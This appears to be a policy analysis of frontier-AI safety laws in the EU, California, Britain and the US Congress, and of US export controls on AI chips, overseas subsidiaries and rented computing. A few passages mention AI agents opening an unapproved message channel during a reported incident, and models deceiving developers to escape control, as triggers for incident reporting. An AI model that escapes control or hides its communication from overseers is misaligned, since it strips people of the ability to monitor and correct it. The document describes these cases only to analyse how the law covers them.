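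California goes further by requiring large developers' frameworks to address the dangers of internal use, including the danger that a model gets around human oversight. Developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments, normally every three months. Officials can therefore learn of a risk before release, but SB 53 gives them no power to stop the work.

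The duty to report incidents is narrower. Under SB 53, loss of control over a model or theft of its weights is a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury, and so is harm on the scale of a catastrophe. Otherwise, a developer must report only if a model deceives it to escape its controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. If the July break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody and did less than $1 billion in damage, OpenAI's duty to report it would depend on whether the agents' unapproved message channel amounted to that kind of deception, and lawyers could argue either way. OpenAI has its headquarters in California, so extending the state's law to foreign companies would not close this coverage gap.

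### Weights that anyone can download

Developers covered by the EU AI Act or SB 53 remain covered if they publish their models' weights. SB 53 counts making a model available for others to copy or modify as deployment, so the developer must publish a report on the model. The EU Act exempts some open-weight providers from writing technical documentation and appointing a representative, but not if the model has systemic risk. A Commission order to withdraw such a model would not affect copies that Europeans had already downloaded.

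A developer can also try to exclude Europe in its licence terms, as Meta did in 2025 for companies and individuals based in the EU in its Llama 4 licence. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, if the original developer has clearly excluded the EU, a company that builds the model into a product and offers it there becomes the model's provider under the Act instead of the original developer. A small European software firm could then have to run safety tests on a model it did not train. The Commission can compel that firm to comply, but the firm may know little about how the model was built, and the developer has no obligations to the Commission.

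### How market access binds a developer

Market-access rules make compliance a condition of sales. A regulator can enforce them by threatening a company's income from customers in its territory, even if it has no power over the company's data centres or head office. Because frontier models are expensive to train, a developer would rather sell one model everywhere than train a separate one for Europe. If it tests that model and fixes its weaknesses in order to sell it in Paris, customers in Jakarta benefit too.

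The strength of the threat depends on how much of its business the company does there. For a company with worldwide turnover above €500 million, the EU's maximum fine works out as:

maximum fine ÷ annual European revenue = 3% ÷ Europe's share of total revenue

For a developer that earns 30 per cent of its revenue in Europe, the maximum fine equals a tenth of a year's European sales, so staying in the market is probably worthwhile even after a penalty. If the share is only 3 per cent, the fine could take a whole year's European sales, and leaving may be cheaper than risking it. Developers can also launch late. Smith (2026) reports in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the Centre for the Governance of AI found companies delayed or withheld 11 per cent of model releases in the EU and 7 per cent in the UK, compared with the US. These figures alone do not prove that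 regulation was the cause.

A developer with no customers in the jurisdiction loses nothing if the regulator bars it from the market. This is true of a Chinese company that serves only its home market and of a state laboratory that builds hacking tools for its own intelligence service. The EU Act would not cover such a laboratory even inside Europe, because it excludes systems used solely for military, defence or national security purposes. Controlling market access is therefore a good way to regulate companies that compete for customers worldwide, including Chinese ones, but it works poorly for non-commercial development.

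### Britain's clause on AI companies abroad

Britain is trying to regulate foreign developers through the domestic services that use their models. The AI minister told Parliament on 12 October that the country could not rely solely on developers to assess and manage the risks of their own systems (Narayan 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). He promised to consider how the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the security rules for essential services, could better protect those services.

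Nuala Polo, UK policy lead at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body that studies AI and society, criticised the plans in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. She said they contained no new regulatory power and no obligation on AI developers, and that incident reporting might apply only to the operators that were the victims. A week later the government tabled an amendment to help officials find out how AI-related cyber incidents happen, with secondary legislation and a consultation to follow, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

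Commentators disagree about how far the clause extends. Smith, who criticises the lack of parliamentary scrutiny, reads it as a power over AI companies anywhere in the world. She says officials could inspect a company, test its systems, require it to test its models and sanction it if it refused. A developer could become a "critical supplier" under the bill if an energy company or a data centre used its model, even if the model was open-weight and the developer had no contract with the user.

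Miller, the chief technology officer of a firm that monitors AI agents, describes a much narrower power in *Cyber security*, and he thinks the bill does too little. He says the clause lets the government gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent, while companies report near misses voluntarily, if at all. When the MP Chi Onwurah asked for an example of what the clause would capture, the minister replied that he might have to write to her.

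Both writers have reasons for their emphasis, and their accounts are partly compatible, since a power to demand information can extend to a supplier abroad. Miller's account better fits the government's stated aim of learning from incidents. Much will depend on the secondary legislation, which can specify who must respond and what happens if they don't. Even on Smith's reading, the clause does not require a licence before release, and it would probably not cover a foreign developer whose model no British service uses.

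The bill's wording was already in doubt before October. An amendment list that the UK Parliament published in August includes a "probing" amendment, the kind peers use to make ministers explain what a text means. Baroness Kidron and Lord Clement-Jones proposed it to find out whether the bill's definition of a digital service includes generative AI models.

In September, ministers were also exploring stronger powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks, according to Howse (2026), in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*. They rejected a "kill switch", a power to have a model switched off in an emergency. The Labour MP Alex Sobel has also introduced a bill to prohibit the development, deployment and operation of superintelligent systems. The bill would also monitor and restrict "precursors", the inputs that could contribute to such a system,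 according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). That might affect training long before a release, but the bill lacks government support and such bills rarely become law.

### Proposals in the US Congress

The leading federal proposal, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), would license auditors rather than developers. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) describes a threshold of 10^26 training operations, which officials could adjust, and duties that grow with the size of the developer. Large developers would have to report safety incidents, and publish and follow a safety framework that covers catastrophic risks, model weight security and deployment decisions. The very largest would also have to hire independent verification organisations, licensed by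 the Commerce Department, to assess them continuously.

The bill would add outside inspection to what California requires. Its official title refers to models in "interstate and foreign commerce", which suggests its sponsors want to use Congress's power over both foreign and domestic commerce. A foreign developer that sells nothing in the United States would still be hard to bind, for the same reasons as under the EU Act.

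Anthropic circulated a different draft in Congress, which Politico published in October. It would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block a model, and no other agency could suspend one (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Independent evaluators would register with Commerce and report imminent risks within 72 hours.

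This would let the federal government stop a release, which SB 53 does not let California do, but critics consider the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Shakeel Hashim of the publication Transformer objects that evaluators could certify themselves and that the draft would make a dangerous model much harder to block. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expects unlicensed auditors to compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price. A developer could pay its evaluator as long as payment did not depend on a favourable result, but it could still choose a lenient evaluator.

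The draft would also override some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. If it displaced SB 53's reports on internal use without creating an equivalent federal duty, it would widen the gap for models used only inside the company. Anthropic has said that the draft's wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company will rewrite it.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a far stricter law, the Artificial Superintelligence Ban Act. Mondaq reports that it would ban superintelligence and halt AI development more generally until the United States had safety regulations. Unlike the disclosure laws, it would stop work inside American laboratories, so its sponsors want other countries to adopt matching rules.

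These proposals will lapse if they have not passed by the time the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, regardless of the November election results. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors would then have to reintroduce it in the new Congress.

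## How did overseas subsidiaries and rented chips fall outside US export controls?

No US safety law can stop a laboratory in Beijing from training a model, so the United States tries to limit the laboratory's access to chips. Its chip controls left two gaps. Chinese companies could rent chips in other countries, because BIS had long treated computing as a service. Their foreign subsidiaries could also buy chips until November 2023, and may have been able to do so again for a year from May 2025.

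### Computing as a service

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first took the view that providing computing power is not an export when it answered a company's 2008 question about cloud computing, then a new business. BIS added that the provider does make an export if it also sends the customer controlled software or unpublished technical manuals (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2009).

BIS added that a cloud provider does not have to ask about a customer's nationality, and that the provider is not the exporter when a foreign customer sends the results of their work abroad. On this reasoning, the provider did not need a licence when a Chinese customer downloaded a model that the customer had trained.

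The main exception was that Americans needed a licence for any service they knew would directly assist missile work in certain countries, or chemical or biological weapons work anywhere. "Knowledge" included being aware that such assistance was highly probable, but general worries about what an AI model might later do would probably not meet that test.

BIS could already restrict remote use by attaching conditions to the hardware. One licence exception let companies ship computers abroad only if nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria could not use them, even over a network. In the 2009 opinion, BIS excused cloud providers from this condition where they could not tell which machine a customer was using.

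An advisory opinion covers only the facts that the company describes. But the Bureau of Industry and Security (2014) referred to this one when another company asked about software that customers use online without downloading, and lawyers came to treat it as the general rule.

### From the chip's destination to the buyer's headquarters

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) imposed the first broad controls on AI chips for China on 7 October 2022, arguing that models trained on the chips could improve weapons and surveillance. It extended the controls to Macau in January 2023 (BIS, 2023). A chip needed a licence if it exceeded limits on both its processing performance and how fast it exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which kept most of the processing performance but exchanged data more slowly, and sold them legally in China. DeepSeek trained its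 V3 model on H800s.

The 2022 licence requirement for these chips depended on their destination. The hypothetical Beijing laboratory's Singapore subsidiary could therefore buy H100s without a licence, as long as it kept them out of China and the other destinations the requirement covered.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed both of these routes in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which took effect that November. The rule dropped the limit on connection speed and adopted the TPP thresholds, which covered the A800 and H800. It also extended the licence requirement to more destinations, including most of the Middle East, though applications for buyers there without a Chinese parent had a presumption of approval. The requirement now applied anywhere in the world to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau. The Singapore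 subsidiary therefore now needed a licence, which BIS would normally refuse.

The new test required sellers to know who owned their customers. BIS did not define "headquartered", but asked the public how to define it and whether sellers could get the information they would need. "Ultimate parent" was also unclear. According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Clarifies That License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, companies asked whether an entity could have more than one. If a Chinese and a Malaysian company each own half of a joint venture in Singapore, whether the venture can buy chips freely could depend on the answer.

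### "For an entity"

The headquarters test applied to chips sent to a third country "for an entity" headquartered in China. These words clearly cover chips that the Singapore subsidiary buys for itself, but it is less clear that they cover chips that a Thai operator buys, owns and rents to the laboratory. The National Law Review article notes that the rule did not expressly include computing delivered as a service.

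Good arguments support the broad reading. "For" can mean "for the benefit of", and BIS may have chosen it deliberately, since it wrote "to an entity" in a related provision on foreign-made chips. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs' *Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) also described the purpose as preventing "cloud or data servers in other countries" from letting Chinese companies continue to train models.

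The EAR define an end-user as someone who receives and ultimately uses the item, and a company that rents computing never receives a chip. Lawyers did not always distinguish between "to" and "for". *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment*, from the law firm Wiley, summarised the provision on foreign-made chips as covering products "to or for" a Chinese entity.

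BIS also asked in the 2023 rule what additional regulations it might need for customers who develop large AI models on rented infrastructure. It would have had less reason to ask if it believed the rule already restricted most rentals to Chinese companies. The question suggests that BIS had not decided how to treat ordinary cloud services, though it is not conclusive because it covered customers of any nationality. BIS publicly adopted a broad reading in November 2026 and also applied it to past conduct.

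### The proposal to identify cloud customers

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed to make American cloud providers verify the identity of their foreign customers and require their foreign resellers to do the same. Providers would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The proposal would have replaced the 2009 position that providers did not have to ask about customers' nationality.

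The proposal was mainly a disclosure rule. The department could have restricted some accounts linked to malicious cyber activity, but most Chinese customers could have kept renting chips after identifying themselves. The rule would not have covered the Thai operator if it rented out its own servers, because the duties applied to American providers and resellers of their services.

The department had not issued a final rule when President Biden left office. President Trump then revoked Executive Order 14110, the legal basis for the reports about AI training. The identity checks rested on a separate order on malicious cyber activity, which Trump had signed in January 2021, so his administration could have completed that part. BIS chose instead to regulate rentals through the sale of chips in its November 2026 rule.

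### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, a week before Biden left office, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) describes its central feature as a worldwide licence requirement for certain advanced chips. The rule aimed to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while still supplying places that accepted security conditions, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. Exceptions to the requirement divided the world into three groups, which commentators called tiers.

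| Tier | Members | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| First | The United States and 18 partners, including Japan, the Netherlands, Taiwan and the United Kingdom | No quantity limit for companies with their headquarters in the tier |
| Second | Most other countries, including India, Poland, Singapore, Switzerland and Thailand | A small annual allowance per customer without a licence; a national limit on larger purchases; more for approved operators |
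| Third | D:5 countries and Macau | Presumption of denial |

The annual allowance in the second tier was 26.9 million TPP per customer, or about 1,700 H100s. The national limit for 2025 to 2027 was 790 million TPP:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 49,900 H100s

Large cloud companies from the first tier could avoid the national limits if BIS approved their security. Approved companies had to keep at least 75 per cent of their AI computing in the first tier and could place no more than 7 per cent in any one country outside it, so a company with a million H100s could put up to 70,000 of them in Thailand. Approved American companies had to keep at least half of their computing in the United States. The rule also controlled model weights.

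The tiers offended friendly governments. Seventeen of the EU's 27 members were in the second tier, and the European Commission argued that the whole Union should be able to buy American chips without limits. Nvidia said the rule would weaken American competitiveness. Microsoft, which could expect to qualify as an approved operator, warned that countries in the second tier would turn to Chinese suppliers if they could not count on American ones. Other companies supported the controls. Anthropic asked for a lower limit on the number of chips that could be bought without a licence, because smugglers could split a large order among several companies.

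Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. On 13 May, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. It said the rule would have burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries. A year later, BIS had neither formally repealed nor replaced the rule, although it had twice drafted replacements, as Hawkins reports for Bloomberg in *Trump officials worry US loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwell chips*.

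The announcement did not restrict rentals. In August 2025 the analyst Paul Triolo told Fortune (2025) that he was focusing on Chinese firms' use of chips in overseas data centres, which he considered a loophole separate from smuggling.

### How the announcement could have freed the subsidiaries

The problem arose because the Diffusion Rule had moved the headquarters test to a different part of the EAR. The regulations divide the controlled chips into a more powerful class, ".a", which includes the H100, and a less powerful class, ".b". In November 2023, BIS had put the headquarters test for both classes in § 744.23, which covers end uses and end users.

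In January 2025 the Diffusion Rule moved the ".a" chips from that test to the new worldwide licence requirement in § 742.6. Exports of these chips to every country then needed a licence unless an exception applied, so no separate rule for Chinese subsidiaries was necessary. The test for ".b" chips stayed in § 744.23.

Then BIS said it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. Exporters widely understood that the older controls on shipments to about 45 countries would continue, but Hawkins found that BIS had said nothing about Chinese customers elsewhere. If the whole worldwide requirement was suspended and the old test no longer covered ".a" chips, a Chinese subsidiary in Singapore or Malaysia could have bought Nvidia's best chips without a licence. It would still have needed one for the weaker ".b" chips, which is probably not what anyone intended.

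The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rejected this reading on 31 May 2026 in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*. It said the licence requirement for Chinese-headquartered companies still applied everywhere outside the United States. BIS reasoned that the decision not to enforce the Diffusion Rule's new requirements did not affect this one, because it dated from 2023.

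"Until further notice", the guidance did not require "bona fide" data centre operators to stop using or servicing chips they already had. Baker McKenzie notes that BIS did not define such operators. Without this relief, an operator could have been liable for continuing to use chips it knew were exported illegally.

### Did a gap ever exist?

"The floodgates have quietly opened", an anonymous paper dated two days before the guidance, argued that Chinese subsidiaries needed no licence. Hawkins reports that the paper circulated widely in the US government and that some Trump officials and export control specialists privately agreed with it. A BIS official replied that no loophole had existed and that any company that had supplied Chinese firms without a licence had broken the law.

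Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, believes the gap was real and that Chinese companies had very likely used it "at scale", according to *US takes step to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms* (2026), a Reuters story in Khaleej Times. One industry source told Reuters that exporters had shipped hundreds of thousands of chips, but Hawkins found it unclear whether any such sales had taken place.

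An Nvidia official told Reuters that the guidance changed nothing for the company, because the Commerce Department had already imposed the licence requirement on it by letter. But most customers buy the chips in servers that other companies assemble, and the letter did not settle what those companies could do. An Nvidia official told Hawkins that Nvidia knew of the legal argument about these server makers. A spokesperson called the loophole a "social media story" and said Nvidia's partners had always acted as though it did not exist.

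BIS has the stronger case on the text, because the worldwide requirement was still in the regulations and announcing that a rule will not be enforced does not repeal it. Baker McKenzie reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, also found that BIS had not completed the notifications needed to put the non-enforcement policy into effect. Some exporters had continued to apply for licences to ship Nvidia chips to Alibaba in Malaysia. The trade lawyers quoted in *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?* (Liu, 2026) also saw the guidance as more a clarification than a new restriction, although China's Ministry of Commerce accused the United States of abusing export controls.

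In its January 2026 rule on H200 sales, BIS had also written that it "maintains" a presumption of denial for Chinese-headquartered companies outside China. This shows that BIS still expected applications for sales to these companies, but it does not establish when a company has to apply, because the policy covers only how officials review applications.

The critics' best argument is that exporters lacked fair warning. After January 2025, an exporter looking for the headquarters test for ".a" chips would have found it only in a rule that BIS had promised not to enforce. A court might hesitate to punish a company that took the promise literally. The anonymous paper claimed that BIS had told one company in writing that it needed no licence, but gave no evidence. The BIS official called the claim false and said the agency was checking its records for other written communications. If such a letter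 exists, that company would have a strong defence, and BIS would have trouble arguing that its position had always been clear.

On present evidence, the licence requirement for subsidiaries remained law, but for a year BIS left exporters unsure whether it would be enforced, so "coverage gap" is not quite the right term. McGuire and the paper also identify a similar problem for chip factories such as Taiwan's TSMC. Their duty to check whether they were making advanced chips for Chinese front companies depended on the same unenforced licence requirement. BIS denies that this loophole exists, too.

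### H200 sales to China

While officials argued over chips for Chinese companies abroad, the government had already decided to let some chips into China itself. The January 2026 policy of case-by-case review covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 qualifies, with the same TPP as the H100 (15,832) but more and faster memory. AMD's MI325X narrowly qualifies with a TPP of 20,919, but Nvidia's newer B200, at about 36,000, does not.

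Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's conditions, total shipments of a product such as the H200 to China and Macau may not exceed half of what its American customers receive. The exporter must certify that the sales will not delay American orders, and an independent American laboratory must test a sample of each batch in the United States. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) notes that the government raised tariffs on chips of this performance at the same time.

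Exporters must also list remote users from China, Russia and six other places, and the buyer must screen out unauthorised users. The presumption of denial still applies if a Chinese company wants the same chips for a subsidiary abroad. The hypothetical laboratory is therefore more likely to get a licence for H200s in Beijing than in Singapore.

The dispute over these licences is about whether to grant them, not whether the law applies. BIS justified the change by citing the national security benefits of American leadership in AI. Supporters, including Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang and the White House adviser David Sacks, argued that sales would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology, deny revenue to Huawei and pay for American research. They also pointed out that the H200 was no longer Nvidia's best chip.

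Critics, including McGuire, replied that the H200 was still far better than anything Chinese companies had been able to buy legally since the 2023 rule ended sales of the H800. The H200 has almost seven times the processing performance of the H20, the strongest Nvidia chip sold in China after that rule, which has a TPP of 2,368. The critics also doubted that sales would do much to slow Huawei, since Beijing wants domestic chips for its own security and can require companies to buy them.

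The disagreement depends partly on the time frame. If Huawei can make only a small fraction of the chips that Chinese developers want, most H200s will add to China's computing power over the next few years rather than replace Huawei's chips. Supporters can accept this and still favour sales if they expect Huawei's output to grow and developers whose software is built around Nvidia's chips to switch slowly. But that benefit depends on China continuing to buy American chips once it has a choice, which American officials cannot guarantee.

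## What does the November 2026 remote-access rule cover, and what does it leave out?

While officials in Washington argued over H200 sales to China, Chinese companies could use more powerful American chips by renting them in nearby countries. The National Law Review article describes demand for chips falling in China and rising in neighbouring countries, where operators built data centres to serve Chinese customers. BIS tried to stop this with the interim final rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, which took effect on 19 November 2026. The rule already binds companies, but BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and may change it afterwards.

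The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) names the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, rather than the Bureau itself, as the rule's drafters. WilmerHale interprets this as a sign of a split within the government over whether to issue the rule. A presidential order now prescribes the term "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".

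The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any foreign data centre that provides a large amount of computing to companies from D:5 countries or Macau. It also requires a licence for most shipments of these chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, whoever the data centre's customers are. Finally, it tightens the duties of chip factories and repeals the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights.

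### The worldwide control

The new § 744.24 of the EAR applies to exports, reexports and transfers of advanced chips and servers containing them. A supplier needs a licence if it has "knowledge" that the chip will go to a data centre that provides, or will provide, more than 12 million aggregate TPP to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau. The control covers both the ".a" and ".b" classes of chip, as well as related software and technology. Group D:5 has 22 members, including Russia, Iran and Cambodia.

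Awareness of a high probability counts as knowledge here too, so a chip seller cannot ignore strong signs that the Thai operator in the running example is building for the Beijing laboratory. But the test applies at the time of the transaction, so a seller who had no reason to suspect this at the time does not break the rule if the operator later signs a contract with the laboratory.

The rule also covers data centres in allied countries. *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a guide by the law firm Katten, warns data centre owners, lenders and suppliers that the rule may affect their customer relationships even in those countries.

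BIS adds up the computing power across "linked data centers", which share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The link can be purely digital. If the Thai operator spreads the laboratory's 2,000 H100s over four networked buildings, the total is still 31.7 million TPP.

It is less clear whether BIS also adds together the computing provided to different customers. The preamble refers to computing provided to "an entity", while WilmerHale describes a total across all covered companies. Suppose three unrelated Chinese companies each rent 300 H100s from the same operator. Each uses less than 5 million TPP, but together they use 14.2 million. A cautious operator would count the combined total.

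The rule still applies if the laboratory uses an intermediary. According to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), the licence requirement extends to computing for a customer not based in a D:5 country if that customer trains or supplies models for someone in one. The requirement would therefore cover a Dubai firm's rental of chips in Thailand to train the laboratory's model.

No licence exceptions apply, but BIS will consider applications case by case. This is more lenient than the presumption of denial the laboratory's Singapore subsidiary would face if it tried to buy the same chips. BIS could therefore approve large rentals, but it would be allowing them deliberately, not because of a gap in the rule.

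The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", which rank or suggest products and content for online shops and social media. The supplier must report the arrangement to BIS, and the system must be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" for this purpose. Systems that generate text, images, audio, video or software are not exempt. For example, a Chinese retailer can rent 5,000 chips in Malaysia to recommend shoes, but it cannot also use them to train a language model.

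### Checking the customer's customers

To show that it lacks knowledge of a prohibited use, a chip seller must now obtain the checks that the foreign data centre runs on its customers. These checks must cover whether anyone in a D:5 country or Macau directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. If the data centre cannot or will not give enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use unless the seller resolves the doubt before the sale.

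The seller must also warn the recipient that a later change to a restricted use needs permission, according to a law-firm summary in the National Law Review (2026). BIS can tell a company directly that particular shipments need a licence. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) points out that old contracts may not entitle an operator to the information it now needs.

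The ownership checks are wider than the licence requirement. If Chinese investors hold 30 per cent of a Singapore company whose headquarters and ultimate parent are in Singapore, the checks should reveal them, but that stake alone would not make the company count as Chinese. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes the licence requirement as also covering companies that people in D:5 countries own or control. The preamble and most of the other law firms refer only to headquarters and ultimate parents, so the narrower reading is probably right. BIS says the ownership checks are meant to stop companies from avoiding the rule through "corporate restructurings or spinoffs".

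### Chips that are already abroad

The rule still applies after a chip arrives. If an operator switches a chip from a permitted use to a prohibited one, BIS treats the change as a transfer within the country, even if the chip doesn't move. Suppose the Thai operator has served local hospitals since 2024 and offers 2,000 H100s to the Beijing laboratory in January 2027. It would need a licence to do so, even if another company had imported the chips.

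Building the chips into foreign equipment does not avoid the rule either. The EAR normally exempt foreign-made goods whose controlled US content is below a set share of their value, usually 25 per cent. Morrison Foerster notes that this "de minimis" exemption is unavailable to anyone who knows of a prohibited use. A server assembled in Taiwan therefore remains under the rule because of its American chips.

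Operators that already provided "significant" computing to covered companies before publication have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. BIS did not define "significant" for this purpose, though A&O Shearman thinks it reasonable to expect that it includes anything above 12 million TPP. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer finds it unclear which existing arrangements qualify. An operator that signed a contract in October but had not switched on the service by 19 November might not count as "already providing" computing, and might need a licence before it starts.

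Goods already on their way on 19 November had 30 days to arrive under the old rules.

### How much computing does the threshold allow?

The National Law Review article calculates how many chips exceed 12 million aggregate TPP. The last column below adds the number of operations those chips would perform in 90 days at 40 per cent of their theoretical 16-bit speed, a plausible rate for a large training run.

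| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed the threshold | Operations in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 | 2.3 × 10^24 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 | 2.3 × 10^24 |
| Nvidia B200 | about 36,000 | 334 | 2.3 × 10^24 |
| Nvidia B300 | about 54,000 | 223 | 1.6 × 10^24 |

For the H100, dividing the TPP by 16 gives the 16-bit speed, 989.5 trillion operations per second. Ninety days contain 7.776 million seconds:

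758 × 989.5 × 10^12 × 0.4 × 7.776 × 10^6 ≈ 2.3 × 10^24

The same calculation for the newer B200, which performs about 2,250 trillion operations per second, is:

334 × 2,250 × 10^12 × 0.4 × 7.776 × 10^6 ≈ 2.3 × 10^24

The results match because TPP already accounts for the difference in speed. The B300 is an exception because its higher TPP comes from its speed on 4-bit numbers, and at 16 bits it is about as fast as the B200. The threshold is therefore about a third stricter for ordinary 16-bit training on B300s.

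One data centre below the threshold is far too small for the largest training runs, but large enough to train a capable and efficient model of late 2024. In 90 days, a group of H100s at the threshold would perform about one forty-third of the 10^26 operations that California and New York use to define a frontier model. It would need more than ten years to perform them all, and about a year to reach the EU's figure of 10^25. DeepSeek's V3 took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, which the same group could perform in a little over four months.

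The threshold is low compared with earlier US rules. It is less than half of the AI Diffusion Rule's annual allowance for a second-tier customer. In 2025 BIS advised exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts, but 95 eight-chip H100 servers exceed the new limit and draw only about 1 megawatt before cooling. Five racks of 72 B200s each also exceed it. Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites to be important subjects in companies' comments to BIS.

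### Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand

BIS chose these five countries because it sees an unacceptable risk that buyers there will divert chips to prohibited users. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to any of these countries, or to transfer chips within them, whatever the quantity or purpose. For example, a supplier needs a licence to send a Thai university one H100 server for weather forecasting. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

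BIS will decide these applications case by case, considering how well the country's own export controls work and how closely its officials cooperate with American enforcement. A Singaporean company's chances therefore depend partly on its government. BIS still presumes approval for the United Arab Emirates and much of the rest of the Middle East, according to A&O Shearman. On paper, a Saudi buyer is now in a better position than a Singaporean one. The Emirates also have an exception for deals that involve only approved entities, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains.

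Recipients with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from this country-based licence, so Microsoft's Malaysian subsidiary can receive chips without one. The supplier must send BIS a monthly report listing the parties, their ultimate parents, the products, and the products' TPP, quantity and destination. A cloud company from an allied state such as Japan has no such exemption if it builds in Malaysia.

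The exemption does not apply to the worldwide control. If Microsoft's Malaysian subsidiary wanted to rent 2,000 H100s to the Beijing laboratory, it would need a licence like any other operator. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer adds that the president recently spoke of possible restrictions on American companies' data centres abroad, though it is unclear whether any policy will follow.

The rule also puts pressure on governments. The Bureau of Industry and Security says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with measures such as import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the US export control system. However, the rule does not oblige Thailand or Brazil to inspect anyone.

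### What remains outside

Under this rule, a Beijing laboratory can still rent chips in Texas without a licence. The National Law Review article explains that the new section restricts exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country, and chips in an American data centre have not been exported. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) likewise finds that BIS has narrowed but not abandoned its old position on cloud computing.

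The rule's omission of data centres inside the United States is a coverage gap if the aim is to keep Chinese developers from training advanced models on American chips. The rule's stated aim is narrower and concerns foreign data centres, perhaps because American officials have other ways to supervise domestic ones. But the most relevant measure, the 2024 proposal to identify foreign cloud customers, never became a final rule. The new rule therefore gives Chinese customers a legal reason to prefer data centres inside the United States.

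The laboratory could also rent 757 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators. Each contract would stay just below 12 million TPP, and the total would be about 120 million. To train a single large model on all of them, the laboratory would have to connect the sites. That might make them "linked", but an operator that saw only its own part might not realise it. The laboratory could run separate experiments, train smaller models and answer users' questions without connecting the sites, so splitting that work between operators would be little disadvantage.

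An older control limits this strategy. BIS now says that § 744.23, the end-use rule it expanded in 2023, already requires a licence when chips go to a data centre whose "exclusive or primary" remote user is a covered company. A company meets this test if it uses more than half of the data centre's total computing, and there is no minimum size. If the laboratory rented 100 of the 150 H100s in a small Thai data centre, it would use only 1.6 million TPP, but a supplier that knew of the plan would still need a licence. To stay outside both controls, the laboratory would have to spread its work over operators with many other customers.

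The new control also leaves out chips that are not subject to the EAR because no US technology went into their design or production, and chips too weak to reach the performance limits. A data centre operator could rent any number of these weaker chips to a Chinese company, because only controlled chips count towards aggregate TPP. Large training runs would be slower and more expensive on the weaker chips.

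The rule legally covers an operator that needs nothing more from American suppliers, but the threat of future export restrictions would hardly deter it. BIS could put the operator on the Entity List, a register of foreign parties that need a licence for specified US items, and it could then lose access to replacement parts and software as well as new chips.

Finally, the rule applies to customers based on where their company is headquartered, regardless of how dangerous their models are. A Swiss or Indian laboratory with weak safeguards can rent as many chips as it likes, and the rule was never meant to prevent this.

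### Were the rentals already illegal?

The 50 per cent test is central to the dispute over past rentals. As WilmerHale describes it, BIS's claim covers only cases where the Chinese company bought the chips or was the data centre's main remote user, which is narrower than the ridicule in the National Law Review article suggests. On this view, if the Beijing laboratory rented 2,000 of the 3,000 H100s in a Thai data centre, the supply of those chips needed a licence. If the data centre had 5,000 H100s, the laboratory used 40 per cent of them, and this test would not have applied.

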